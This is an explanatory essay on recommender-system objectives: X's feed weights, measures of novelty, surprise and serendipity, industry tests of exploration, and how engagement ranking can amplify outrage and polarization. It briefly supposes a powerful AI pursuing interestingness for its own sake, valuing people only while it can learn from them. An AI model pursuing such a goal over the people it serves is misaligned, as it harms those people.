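# Do objectives that reward novelty and interest harm people? Evidence from recommender systems, and what it implies for a powerful AI

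## What recommender systems optimize, and how novelty and interest are measured

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the field to the early 1990s, when researchers at Xerox PARC built Tapestry to filter email, and the GroupLens project began recommending news items that like-minded readers had rated highly. Recommender systems now choose much of what people watch on YouTube and Netflix, hear on Spotify and read on social networks.

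Every recommender system has a target, a number that the software tries to make as large as possible. Commercial systems mostly target engagement, meaning the things users do with an item that a platform can count, such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. Some researchers have argued for rewarding novelty or surprise as well. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of target harms people, and there are experiments supporting several sides. The dispute also bears on what would happen to people if a far more powerful AI system pursued interestingness for its own sake across a whole civilization.

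Everyday speech often blurs novelty, interest and the ability to hold attention, but this dispute requires separating them. An insult from a familiar opponent can hold a reader's attention without being new, while a random string of letters is new but uninteresting.

### How a feed is built

X, formerly Twitter, has the best-documented large feed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes X as the only major social network that publishes parts of its recommendation code. It also reports researchers' complaint that outsiders can learn too little about how the platform works from the code alone. The published code still shows the feed's general design.

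X (2026) published a description of the feed alongside the code in May 2026. The system first gathers candidate posts. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another converts the user's history and each post from other accounts into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.

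Next comes prediction. A neural network takes in the user's record of past actions and estimates, for every remaining candidate, how likely the user is to perform each of 15 actions. Most are welcome ones, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering on the post. Four are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

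score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of that release, gives the weight of a like as 0.5, a reply as 5, a copied link as 20 and a report as −234. Suppose the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it. Each prediction adds 0.05 to the post's score. A 1-in-2,000 chance that the user will report the post subtracts about 0.12, which pushes the total below zero. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of other people's actions, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is a misreading. Rare actions carry large weights partly because their probabilities are small.

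The last step adjusts the list. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps about 44%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Another procedure penalizes posts that resemble one another, giving up some score for more variety. Fifty posts remain, and the user sees 35 of them.

These numbers go out of date quickly. Mick (2026), who follows each release of the code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" was −43.2 in August and −55.72 in early December. By then, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708.

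Novelty is not one of the 15 predicted actions, but other parts of the X feed's pipeline favor it. The filter removes posts the user has already seen, the variety step reduces repetition, and an exploration rule can lift one little-seen post by a small author to around position 15 or 16. The exploration rule is the closest the pipeline comes to rewarding rarity, and it affects about one place in a feed of 35. The rest of the ranking is based on a combination of predicted reactions. By August the model was predicting about sixty quantities, including how many seconds a user would spend looking at a post.

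So an experiment that compares a feed like this one with a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) tests the whole blend and cannot isolate the effect of rewarding novelty. Almost no deployed system rewards only novelty, so there is little evidence about what that would do.

### What the target stands in for

A reply is a proxy, a measurable target used in place of what the designers want, which might be a satisfied user or a profitable company. Early recommenders used star ratings as their proxy, asking people to rate items from one to five and trying to predict the ratings. Castells and Jannach describe the field's later shift to observed behaviour, which is far more plentiful but noisier, because people don't always like what they buy.

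The two kinds of data reflect two ideas of what people want. Stated preference is what people say they want to see when asked, and revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests. A user may say in a survey that the feed has too much political quarrelling, yet reply to every quarrel they see. A system trained on replies will then show that user more quarrels. The X pipeline relies almost entirely on revealed preference, and the closest it comes to using stated preference is the "not interested" button. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time Instead* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading. Reading to the end may well be a better sign of interest than a like, but it is still behaviour, and people also finish reading things they wish they had not opened.

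A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas a proxy stands in for some other goal. A company that uses replies as a proxy for satisfaction has a reason to change the weight it gives them if they turn out to be a bad guide. An agent whose terminal goal is interestingness has no further purpose by which to judge whether interestingness is a good goal.

### Novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity

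Novelty is how unfamiliar an item is, and there are two main ways to put a number on it. One looks at users in general and treats novelty as rarity:

novelty(i) = −log₂(share of users who have met item i)

An item that half of all users have encountered scores 1 bit. Each further halving of that share adds one bit, so an item that one user in 1,000 has encountered scores about 10 bits. Castells and Jannach also give a simpler version, one minus the share of users who have encountered the item, which is the probability that a randomly chosen user has not. Both versions rank items in the same order, but going from one user in 1,000 to one in a million raises the simple score only from 0.999 to 0.999999, while it doubles the logarithmic score to about 20 bits. A system that maximizes the logarithmic score therefore gains much more from recommending very obscure items.

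The other way looks at one user's history. For a music service, Zhao and Lee (2016), in *How Much Novelty is Relevant?*, averaged three quantities:

novelty(u, i) = (F + R + D) / 3

F is high when user u has seldom played the track or its artist, R is high when the last play was long ago, and D is high when the track's genre tags differ from what the user usually hears. A new track by an artist the user has never played gets the maximum score on F and R, but may score lower on D if the user often listens to that genre. A worldwide hit can be entirely novel on this measure for a listener who has never come across it, but it is never entirely novel on the rarity measure.

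Unexpectedness compares a recommended list R with a set E of items that the user would have expected, for instance things like those in the user's history, or the picks of a very basic recommender:

unexpectedness(R) = (number of items in R that are not in E) / (number of items in R)

If seven songs out of ten were predictable, the list scores 0.3. Serendipity also requires that the user find the surprising items relevant or valuable. The simplest way to compute it is to count only the unexpected items that suit the user. If only one of the three unpredictable songs suits the user, serendipity is 0.1.

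Castells and Jannach point out that random recommendations typically score extremely high on novelty and extremely low on relevance. A designer who maximizes novelty alone is therefore aiming at something close to random selection. A song made of static can be as rare and unexpected as anything in the catalogue, but its serendipity is zero because it fails the relevance condition.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Recommendation Serendipity with Objective Data-driven Factor Investigation*, reviewed more than 130 articles and found that researchers often use one name for several different quantities, or several names for the same one. Some call an item that few users have encountered "novel", while others call it "unexpected".

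The formulas also may not capture what users experience as serendipity. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made through recommenders. They concluded that an encounter feels serendipitous when the user was not looking for it and finds it fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. Their framework allows for rediscovering a lapsed taste, which a measure that counts only items new to the user would miss. They also note that researchers often compute relevance as similarity to the user's profile and novelty as distance from it, so a serendipitous item has to be both similar to the profile and distant from it. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these experiences are, but they are a reason to check how a study measured "serendipity" before accepting its conclusions.

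### Surprise, learning and interest

Novelty and surprise are different, though many papers treat them as the same. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) says that detecting novelty means checking memory for a previous encounter, while surprise comes from a mismatch between what was expected and what happens. A song a listener knows by heart can still surprise them if it plays during a news broadcast.

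The oldest measure of surprise comes from information theory. It is −log₂ of the probability that the observer had given to the event, often called surprisal. Its weakness is that it gives full credit to meaningless accidents. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, proposed to measure how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability P(M) for each hypothesis M about the world. After seeing data D, the observer updates these to P(M | D). Then

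Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Take a user who comes across an unfamiliar account and thinks it equally likely that the account posts only about chess or that it posts half about chess and half about politics. A post about politics then had a probability of one in four, which makes 2 bits of surprisal. It also settles the question, since a pure chess account would never have posted it. The belief in the mixed account goes from one half to certainty, and that is 1 bit of Bayesian surprise. A post about chess would have moved the user's beliefs only slightly, by about 0.08 bits.

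*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) writes surprisal as the sum of Bayesian surprise and the uncertainty that remains after the observer has updated. In the example, the other bit of surprisal is this remaining uncertainty, which is due to chance, because a mixed account could just as easily have posted about chess that day.

Television static is an extreme case of high surprisal with little Bayesian surprise. If each of 100 pixels is black or white at random, every frame has 100 bits of surprisal. The first frame may well change the viewer's beliefs, because the viewer was expecting a programme. Once the viewer has recognized the static, further frames change no beliefs, so their Bayesian surprise is zero. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses this case under Itti and Baldi's name for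 it, the "snow-screen paradox".

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a theory of interest on a similar thought. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer that stores everything it has experienced and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Any regularity in the data allows a shorter code, as the law of gravity allows a short description of a great many falling apples. What counts as interesting is the improvement:

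interest = (bits needed to encode the history before learning) − (bits needed to encode the same history after learning)

Under Schmidhuber's measure, if a newly noticed pattern cuts an observer's records from 1,000 bits to 400, the reward is 600. The same pattern brings no reward the next day, because the observer already knows it. A dark room soon stops being rewarding because it becomes perfectly predictable, and white noise is never rewarding because it cannot be compressed. Schmidhuber's earliest version, from 1990, rewarded prediction error itself. The follow-up work in 1991 rewarded improvement instead, because noise produces errors forever.

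Progress depends on the observer. The digits of π pass simple statistical tests for randomness, yet a short program can generate all of them. An observer that could only count how often each digit occurs would see just noise, but one that could find the program would make enormous progress.

Psychologists who study interest as an emotion have reached a compatible view. In the account Paul Silvia developed in the 2000s, people become interested when they judge that something is new or complex and that they can understand it. Novelty that they don't expect to understand tends to confuse them. This fits an older idea, the Wundt curve, on which Zhao and Lee built their music recommender. As novelty increases, interest rises to a peak and then falls, since too little novelty bores people and too much makes them anxious. The peak differs from person to person. If that is right, no single amount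 of novelty is best for everyone, and a system that simply maximizes novelty will give nearly all of its users too much.

### Interesting to whom

An interestingness objective rewards a system for finding or producing what is interesting. The term can refer to two quite different targets, because every definition of "interesting" that depends on learning needs an observer, and the term doesn't specify which observer is meant.

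If the observer is a human being, the system scores well when people encounter things they can learn from or enjoy making sense of, so its score depends on what happens in their minds. If the observer is the system itself, it scores well when its own model of the world improves, and people affect the score only while the system can still learn from them. A person whose habits it could already predict perfectly would add no more to the score than the dark room.

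Schmidhuber writes mainly about the case in which the learner is its own observer. His formal framework can add curiosity to an external reward, such as a penalty for bumping into walls, but he focuses initially on agents whose external reward is always zero, so interest is their only reward. He openly assumes that explaining the past is good, and he deliberately sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

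Feeds loosely fit the human-observer target, because they use predicted engagement as a proxy for what interests people. Nothing in the X pipeline rewards the ranking model for learning something new to it. Experiments on feeds therefore give direct evidence only about attempts, mostly crude ones, to serve human interest.

### How researchers measure harm

Affective polarization, one of the two main kinds of outcome in the experiments, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55. The gap doesn't measure disagreement about policy, so it can widen even if people's policy opinions stay the same.

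Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. To measure life satisfaction, they ask people to rate their life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. To measure mood, they ask how happy, anxious or sad people have felt over the past few weeks, or how they feel at the moment a phone prompts them to answer. Clinical questionnaires count symptoms of depression or anxiety. One measure can change without another. An evening of scrolling, for example, might improve someone's mood for an hour without changing their life satisfaction.

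Because the scales differ, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), the SD being a measure of how widely people's scores are spread:

effect in SD = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) / SD of the scores

Suppose thermometer ratings of the opposing party have an SD of 20 degrees and a changed feed raises them by 2 degrees, an effect of 0.1 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the changed feed scores at about the 54th percentile of the comparison group, up from the 50th. An effect of 0.5 SD would put that person at about the 69th. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. It was never meant for judging policies that reach a billion people, where a shift too small for any one person to notice may still matter in total.

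The margin of error matters as much as the estimate. If a study finds an effect of 0.02 SD with a margin of error of 0.10 SD, its data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.08 SD to a rise of 0.12 SD. Such a result makes large effects unlikely over the weeks the study lasted, but it doesn't show that the feed has no effect.

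## The view that recommending the new and surprising serves people

Many engineers who build recommender systems worry that feeds contain too little novelty. They object to pure exploitation, which means recommending only what the system predicts the user will like. Suppose someone watches two baking videos. The system recommends more, the person watches a few because little else is on the page, and the system counts those views as further evidence of a taste for baking. It never shows the person astronomy videos, so it never learns whether they would have enjoyed them. After some weeks, the feed is narrow and the person is bored with it.

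The remedy is exploration, which means recommending some items whose appeal is uncertain. User exploration looks for new interests a person might have, while item exploration looks for an audience for new or little-seen items. Both have a downside, since some of the guesses will be wrong. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, write that ordinary tests often find exploration leaves engagement unchanged or lowers it. Engineers who favour it anyway expect the benefits to come later.

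Besides psychologists' experiments on boredom, there is some evidence from a working feed outside the industry. In *Surprise me!*, Lin, Trilling and colleagues studied 118 Dutch adults who used a university-built news app in the winter of 2023–24. Each page offered nine articles. The middle one was random for everybody and sat behind a "surprise box" that hid its headline. For about half the users, the other eight resembled articles they had clicked before, and for the rest they were random. The share of clicks that went to the box was 11 percentage points higher among people with the personalized feed, almost all of whom also complained about sameness.

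The recommender was deliberately simple and probably narrower than a commercial feed, so the result mainly shows that people tire of heavy repetition, not that they like random surprises. In the random-feed group, the box held the same kind of article as every other slot, yet people rated the articles they opened from it about 0.6 points less relevant on a scale from 0 to 5. Unlike an ordinary headline, the box didn't let readers judge whether an article was worth opening.

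### Rewarding only the surprises people enjoy

The most detailed industrial study of user exploration comes from Google. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) added three exploration methods to a recommender on a platform with billions of users. The recommender uses a person's recent activity to give each of 10 million items a probability of being recommended. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a recommendation more likely if similar ones led to positive feedback on the item itself and on what the user did afterwards.

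The first method adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the system spreads its probabilities:

objective = expected reward + α × entropy

When a system chooses between two items, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an even split has 1 bit. The entropy bonus therefore rewards the system for being less predictable, whatever users think of the results. A larger α makes its choices closer to random. The bonus is the closest thing in this line of work to a reward for novelty alone.

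For the second method, Chen and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity and apply it to the user, so that a discovery is an interest the system did not know the user had. The reward becomes

reward = c × R if the item reveals a previously unknown interest, and R otherwise

where R is the user's feedback and c is a number greater than 1. An item reveals an unknown interest if the user responds well to it and its topic differs from everything the user has recently engaged with. The researchers sorted items into 10,000 topics according to which items people tend to use one after another. In the live tests "recently" meant the past seven days, so going back to a hobby dropped a fortnight earlier would count as a discovery.

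This reward is multiplicative. The usual way to build curiosity into a learning system is additive:

reward = R + c × surprise

The difference matters a great deal for users. Suppose c = 4, and surprise is 1 for a video on an unfamiliar topic and 0 for any other.

| Video | Feedback R | Additive reward | Multiplicative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic, well liked | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar topic, liked | 2 | 6 | 8 |
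| Unfamiliar topic, ignored | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Under the additive rule, an unfamiliar video that the user ignores gets a higher reward than a familiar one the user likes, so a system can score well by showing unfamiliar videos that nobody wants. The multiplicative rule gives ignored videos no reward. It also separates good surprises from mediocre ones more sharply. An unfamiliar video with feedback of 1 would get 5 under the additive rule, one point less than the unfamiliar video in the table, but 4 under the multiplicative rule, half as much as the video in the table. Chen and colleagues chose the multiplicative form for these reasons and report tests of that form only.

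The third method marks each item in the user's history that was both surprising and welcome, which helps the network give those items more weight when it recommends the next item.

### The results at Google

In tests on stored data, the entropy bonus at α = 0.5 and the multiplicative reward both raised the share of recommended pairs that were on different topics from 78% to 86%. The entropy bonus also produced rarer items. But the share of serendipitous recommendations, meaning those from a new topic that the user had responded well to, fell from 3.7% to 3.3% with the entropy bonus and rose to 4.4% with the multiplicative reward. Adding the memory brought it to 4.6%.

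The researchers then ran live tests, randomly assigning users to either the changed system or the original. The entropy bonus again made recommendations more varied and novel, but it did not significantly raise the platform's main measure of user enjoyment, and the stronger setting did slightly worse. The multiplicative reward, with c = 4, raised enjoyment significantly, and the gain grew over the six-week test. Users also engaged with more topics than the comparison group, and that difference grew too. Adding the memory produced a further gain in a two-week test. The reward and the memory both increased the number of days people came back, and the memory also turned more occasional visitors into frequent ones.

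The entropy bonus provided as much variety as the successful method and more rarity, so neither quality can explain why that method succeeded. Accuracy, meaning how well the system predicts what users will choose, doesn't explain it either, because people preferred the multiplicative version to the original system even though it was less accurate. Serendipity is the only one of the four qualities on which the successful versions beat both the original and the entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues only hypothesize that serendipity explains the success. That caution is fair, since comparing a handful of systems can't rule out a difference that nobody measured. One of their results also doesn't fit this explanation neatly. When they defined surprise by creator instead of by topic, users met more new creators they liked in the stored data, but the live test showed no gain in enjoyment.

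The multiplicative reward hardly changed how rare the recommended items were. The surprises that helped were mostly items of ordinary popularity that lay outside the user's habits. If this holds elsewhere, people benefit more from items that are new relative to their own history than from items that are rare across all users.

### Finding an audience for new items

Exploration can also help people indirectly, by finding good new material. This is hard to measure with an ordinary test because the benefit spreads to both groups. If half of the users get a system that promotes unknown videos, the videos that become popular are soon available to the other half too, and the difference between the groups disappears.

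Su and colleagues, working on a large short-video platform, solved the problem by splitting the videos as well as the users. They might assign 5% of users and 5% of videos to the exploring system and another 5% of each to the ordinary one, and neither group of users could see the other's videos. The proportions have to match because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would spread their attention too thinly to change it.

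The exploring system reserved some places in the feed for new or little-seen videos. Once a video reached a set number of positive interactions, it lost this help, and only its later success counted. Within a week, the number of videos that gained more than 100 further positive interactions was 119% higher than in the ordinary group. Over three months, the numbers passing 10,000, 1 million and 10 million were higher by 48%, 51% and 54% respectively. These similar increases of about half suggest that exploration was finding future hits as well as modest successes. Creators in the exploring group also began to produce more videos that found an audience.

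Su and colleagues tested whether viewers, and not only creators, would benefit from having more successful videos. For four weeks, they hid a random share of all videos from each user, keeping the same videos hidden throughout. The number of "satisfied daily active users" fell, and the drop grew over the four weeks. It was roughly proportional to the reduction in the number of successful videos.

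The argument that exploration makes viewers happier is therefore weak at one step. The test removed videos at random rather than only those that exploration had uncovered. It also measured the effect of having fewer videos, whereas exploration adds them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that extra videos may stop helping at some point.

In another test, the system ranked each video by a random draw from its range of plausible scores. Suppose the estimated chance that a user will finish a video is 60% for a familiar kind, with no uncertainty, and 50% for a new kind, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The new video will rank higher in about three draws out of ten, and each viewing narrows the range. Over six weeks, this system had more satisfied daily users than the ordinary one, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. This tests the claim better than the removal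 experiment did, because it added exploration and measured the effect on viewers.

### Surveys of shoppers and film viewers

The Google studies infer enjoyment mostly from behaviour, but in two earlier surveys researchers asked users directly about surprise. For *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, a separate team, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), surveyed users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao over the winter of 2017–18. Each volunteer saw one recommended product and answered nine questions about it. Of the 3,039 who joined, the researchers kept 2,401 after removing careless and duplicate answers, and analysed 2,348 after dropping outliers.

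Each shopper saw products chosen by one of four algorithms, assigned at random. The first recommended the most-clicked products to every shopper. The second favoured products relevant to the shopper's past behaviour, and the third, the novelty algorithm, favoured categories outside it. The fourth adjusted the novelty algorithm to fit the shopper's tastes more closely, using the order in which people had clicked on things. The table gives average ranks among all the answers, so a higher number means stronger agreement, and an average answer would rank about 1,175.

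| Algorithm | Satisfied | Unexpected | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most clicked | 1,013 | 1,301 | 1,048 |
| Relevance | 1,155 | 1,178 | 1,169 |
| Novelty | 1,184 | 1,102 | 1,130 |
| Serendipity | 1,340 | 1,122 | 1,346 |

The serendipity algorithm satisfied shoppers most and also scored highest on intention to buy. Shoppers found the most-clicked products the most unexpected and the least satisfying, presumably because many could not see why the app had picked them. These results are useful to a company choosing an algorithm, but they are weaker evidence for the value of surprise than they look. Shoppers also rated the serendipity algorithm's products the most relevant and the most timely, and less unexpected than the most-clicked ones, so the algorithm may have done best because it was better at guessing what people wanted.

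Chen and colleagues also modelled how the answers were related. Shoppers who called the product a "pleasant surprise" tended to be satisfied, and this link was about as strong as the links from relevance and timeliness to satisfaction. The direct link from novelty was only about a quarter as strong. But part of the first link comes from the wording, since someone who has just called a product a pleasant surprise is unlikely to call it unsatisfying. The results on curiosity are more informative. Shoppers who scored high on a curiosity questionnaire were significantly more satisfied with the serendipity algorithm than with the novelty or relevance algorithms, while among less curious shoppers the differences were smaller and not significant.

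The other survey gave a less favourable result, which researchers have described in different ways. *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback* reports a 2017 survey by Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues, who asked 475 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, about 2,146 films they had recently rated. The researchers combined two kinds of novelty with four kinds of unexpectedness to make eight definitions of serendipity. A film could be unexpected because the user had not expected to enjoy it, would not have found it alone, thought it unlike their usual films, or was surprised that the site recommended it.

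Only the first kind of unexpectedness significantly affected satisfaction, and the effect was negative. When users had not expected to enjoy a film, the odds that they would agree more strongly with "I am glad I watched this movie" were about 60% lower. Serendipity had no significant effect on satisfaction under any of its eight full definitions, though under seven of them it was associated with users feeling that the film had broadened their tastes.

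This explains the conflicting accounts. The Taobao researchers wrote that no definition of serendipity affected satisfaction in the MovieLens survey, which is true of the eight combinations. Kotkov and colleagues warn in their summary that one variation of unexpectedness hurts satisfaction, and taken alone, that variation does. The two combinations that contained it also had negative estimates, but they covered only 77 and 91 films and the significance test was very strict, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

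The survey covered only films that users had rated at least 3.5 stars out of 5, so it found the penalty among surprises that had turned out fairly well and missed those that had gone badly. On the other hand, people were recalling their expectations weeks or months later, and some who felt lukewarm about a film may have wrongly remembered expecting little from it. Either way, the survey does not support the idea that surprise makes people happier with a film, though it does suggest that surprise widens their tastes.

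### How much novelty, and when

If people differ in how much surprise they want, giving everyone the same amount should please some and annoy others. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *An Industrial Framework for Personalized Serendipitous Recommendation in E-commerce*, tested this on the Chinese shopping site JD.com in early 2023. When the recommender gave every shopper the same degree of novelty, shoppers scrolled 1.16% further but clicked 0.80% less, which suggests they were searching harder for something they wanted. A version that predicted when each shopper would welcome unfamiliar products raised clicks by 0.80%.

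The researchers credit the personal timing for the improvement, but the two versions also differed in how many unfamiliar categories they displayed. The uniform version increased that number by 10.57%, and the personalized version increased it by 3.23%. The test didn't include a uniform version with a smaller increase, which might have done as well as the personalized one.

A later experiment at YouTube did vary the amount of novelty. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate whether a user opening the home page wanted to explore, meaning watch a channel new to them, or wanted something familiar. The system then fills the page from the top, and after placing each video it revises its estimate as if the user had passed over that video. If it starts with a 60% chance that the user wants to explore, and a 50% chance that an explorer would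 like the first unfamiliar video, treating that video as rejected lowers the 60% to about 43%. Familiar videos then have a better chance at the next position, so the page ends up with videos for either mood.

As the researchers strengthened this procedure, novelty and variety rose steadily and relevance fell steadily. The number of daily users peaked at a middle setting. This fits the Wundt curve, on which interest rises with novelty and then falls, although daily use is only a rough sign of interest. At the best setting, the platform's measure of enjoyment rose by 0.09% and daily users by 0.05%. For a service with a billion daily users, a 0.05% increase would mean half a million more people each day, but the change was too small for the average user to notice.

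### Language models that propose new interests

All these systems look for new interests in records of what people have already done on the platform, and the platform's past recommendations shaped those records. In 2025, engineers described systems that try to escape this feedback loop by using a large language model to suggest what else a person might like. The model can draw on general knowledge about people and products that click records don't contain.

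*Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to recommend unexpected items on Dewu, a Chinese shopping and community app with tens of millions of users. The model receives a user's age, gender and searches from the past 30 days. It infers the need behind a search, then names other products or topics that would meet the same need. For example, it might infer from a search for hiking boots that the user wants to spend weekends outdoors, and then suggest binoculars. To reduce mistakes, the system runs several copies of the model that critique one another's answers before producing a final one. Language models are too slow to do this while a page loads, so the system stores each user's suggested interests for up to a week and retrieves matching items when the user opens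 the app.

In a test on 10% of Dewu's users, the share of items shown from categories missing from a user's last 200 clicks rose by 4.62%, and the share of clicks on such items rose by 4.85%. Average viewing time rose by only 0.15%. People accepted the unfamiliar items about as readily as before and spent almost the same amount of time on the app. Yong and colleagues conclude that the system improves the user experience, but they report no survey of users. They scored the model's suggestions for 1,000 users against a written standard, and 96% received the top mark, which requires a "pleasant surprise". Those scores are judgements about what should please people, and the live test recorded only users' behaviour.

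Yong and colleagues also describe SERAL, a related system at Alibaba in which a language model writes a profile of the user and then recommends surprising items. Its developers trained it on human judgements, which brings people's opinions into the system at an earlier stage. Researchers still need to find out whether either system's suggestions benefit users.

### Satisfaction is not the same as welfare

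Critics can accept all these results and still doubt that novelty serves people. The experiments measured clicks, intentions to buy, return visits and satisfaction with the service, but not whether people's lives went better. In most cases, the company running the service measured these outcomes. Chen and colleagues at Google describe it as desirable for occasional visitors to become frequent users. By that standard, someone who went from opening the app on three days in a fortnight to opening it nearly every day by the end of the test would count as a success, even if they had been trying to cut down.

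The engineers can reasonably reply that people tend to leave a service that keeps disappointing them, so it is harder to trick people into returning over several weeks than into clicking. Some of the measures also use surveys, so they partly reflect what people say they prefer. And the companies published unflattering results, including the entropy bonus that achieved nothing and the uniform dose of novelty that lost clicks, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole literature as marketing.

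But outsiders cannot tell how much of each measure reflects what people said in surveys. Su and colleagues count a user as satisfied when a model predicts a good survey answer, and the model may be less reliable for unfamiliar videos because it has less data on them. YouTube's enjoyment measure combines viewing time, surveys and checks on content quality, but Wang and colleagues keep its exact definition vague for business reasons, so a rise of 0.09% could come from better survey answers or just from longer viewing. They also withhold the length of the experiment.

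The signals that prompt a system to recommend something new are ambiguous too. In the YouTube study, the model was more likely to predict that users wanted to explore when they were late in a long session or tended to abandon videos before the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that users explore once they have caught up with their favourites. The same pattern would also fit a tired person who is no longer enjoying anything and would do better to stop. If so, a well-timed surprise keeps that person watching, and the company counts this as a gain.

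The multiplicative reward has a similar weakness. It screens out surprises that nobody responds to, but relies on the platform's feedback to identify the good ones. If that feedback includes watch time or replies, an infuriating video on an unfamiliar topic can get the bonus as easily as a delightful one. None of these experiments measured hostility or affective polarization. Measuring those requires a different kind of study, such as a field test of politically surprising posts.

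## The view that ranking by attention spreads outrage

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by how much engagement a system predicts from each user. Infuriating posts can hold a reader's attention as well as delightful ones, and critics of this kind of ranking think infuriating posts often hold it better. They argue that the ranking spreads more hostility than users would choose and gives people a false picture of what others think. Their evidence comes from feeds that reward reactions rather than novelty.

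### How a feed could learn to favour hostility

The psychologist William Brady and three colleagues set out a version of the theory in 2023. People learn how to behave partly by watching others, but they can't watch everyone equally. Brady and colleagues argue that people attend most readily to "PRIME" (prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional) information. This habit may once have served people well, because in a village it is useful to hear an angry accusation that someone is stealing food, and the accuser can't repeat it to a million strangers.

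In Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023), Brady argues that the algorithm's objective differs from the goals of people who are learning from one another, and that the combination can do harm. Brady doesn't accuse engineers of setting out to cause conflict.

A ranking system can favour anger without any instruction to do so. Take X's August 2026 weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Suppose the system is comparing two posts for one user. The first is a photograph of a garden, with an 8% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply. The second insults supporters of the other party. It has a 2% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a report. Before any later adjustments, the scores are

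garden: 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 5 = 0.05

insult: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.0001 × 234 ≈ 0.087

The insult ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the garden post. The ranking also counts unwelcome reactions, and the garden post would rank higher if the chance of the user reporting the insult rose above about 1 in 3,900. But a user can be very annoyed by a post without reporting it. The higher position brings the insult more readers and replies. The system learns from those replies, and authors who notice what gets attention have a reason to write more of it.

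Early evidence for this view was at most suggestive. In 2021, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* linked posts about the opposing political group to higher engagement on two of the largest platforms. The finding was a correlation, and the researchers couldn't tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed to it.

The users who react are also an unusual group. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small model to show why this matters. Readers arrive one at a time at a ranked list of news articles, each with a political stance from far left to far right. A reader clicks on one article and may then highlight it, which stands for liking or sharing. The click raises the article's popularity, and popular articles move up the list:

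increase in popularity = 1 + η if the reader highlights the article, and 1 otherwise

Here η is the reward for active engagement. Suppose strongly partisan readers highlight 20% of the articles they click on and moderate readers highlight 5%. If η is 0, every click counts the same. If η is 100, the highest value the researchers tried, a strong partisan's click adds 21 on average and a moderate's adds 6, so the partisan's click has three and a half times the influence.

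A second setting controls personalization. At its maximum, clicks by readers in the centre and on the right don't affect the list shown to left-leaning readers, so the far left strongly influences what moderate left-wing readers see. The same thing happens on the right.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the model on people they recruited online. As they expected, readers preferred articles that matched their own views, and those with more extreme views highlighted more. In another experiment, people's clicks changed the list that later participants saw. People read more extreme articles, and left- and right-wing readers differed more in what they read, when the list had strong personalization and a strong reward for highlighting than when it had neither. The experiment changed both settings at once, so only the simulations separate their effects. It measured what people read, so it doesn't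 show whether their opinions changed.

In the last step of the theory, people misjudge one another. Someone who sees twenty furious posts may conclude that most people are furious, even though a few prolific authors wrote them all. Brady's own account of the theory in The Conversation, *Social media algorithms warp how people learn from each other, research shows*, describes this "false polarization" as a possible source of real political conflict.

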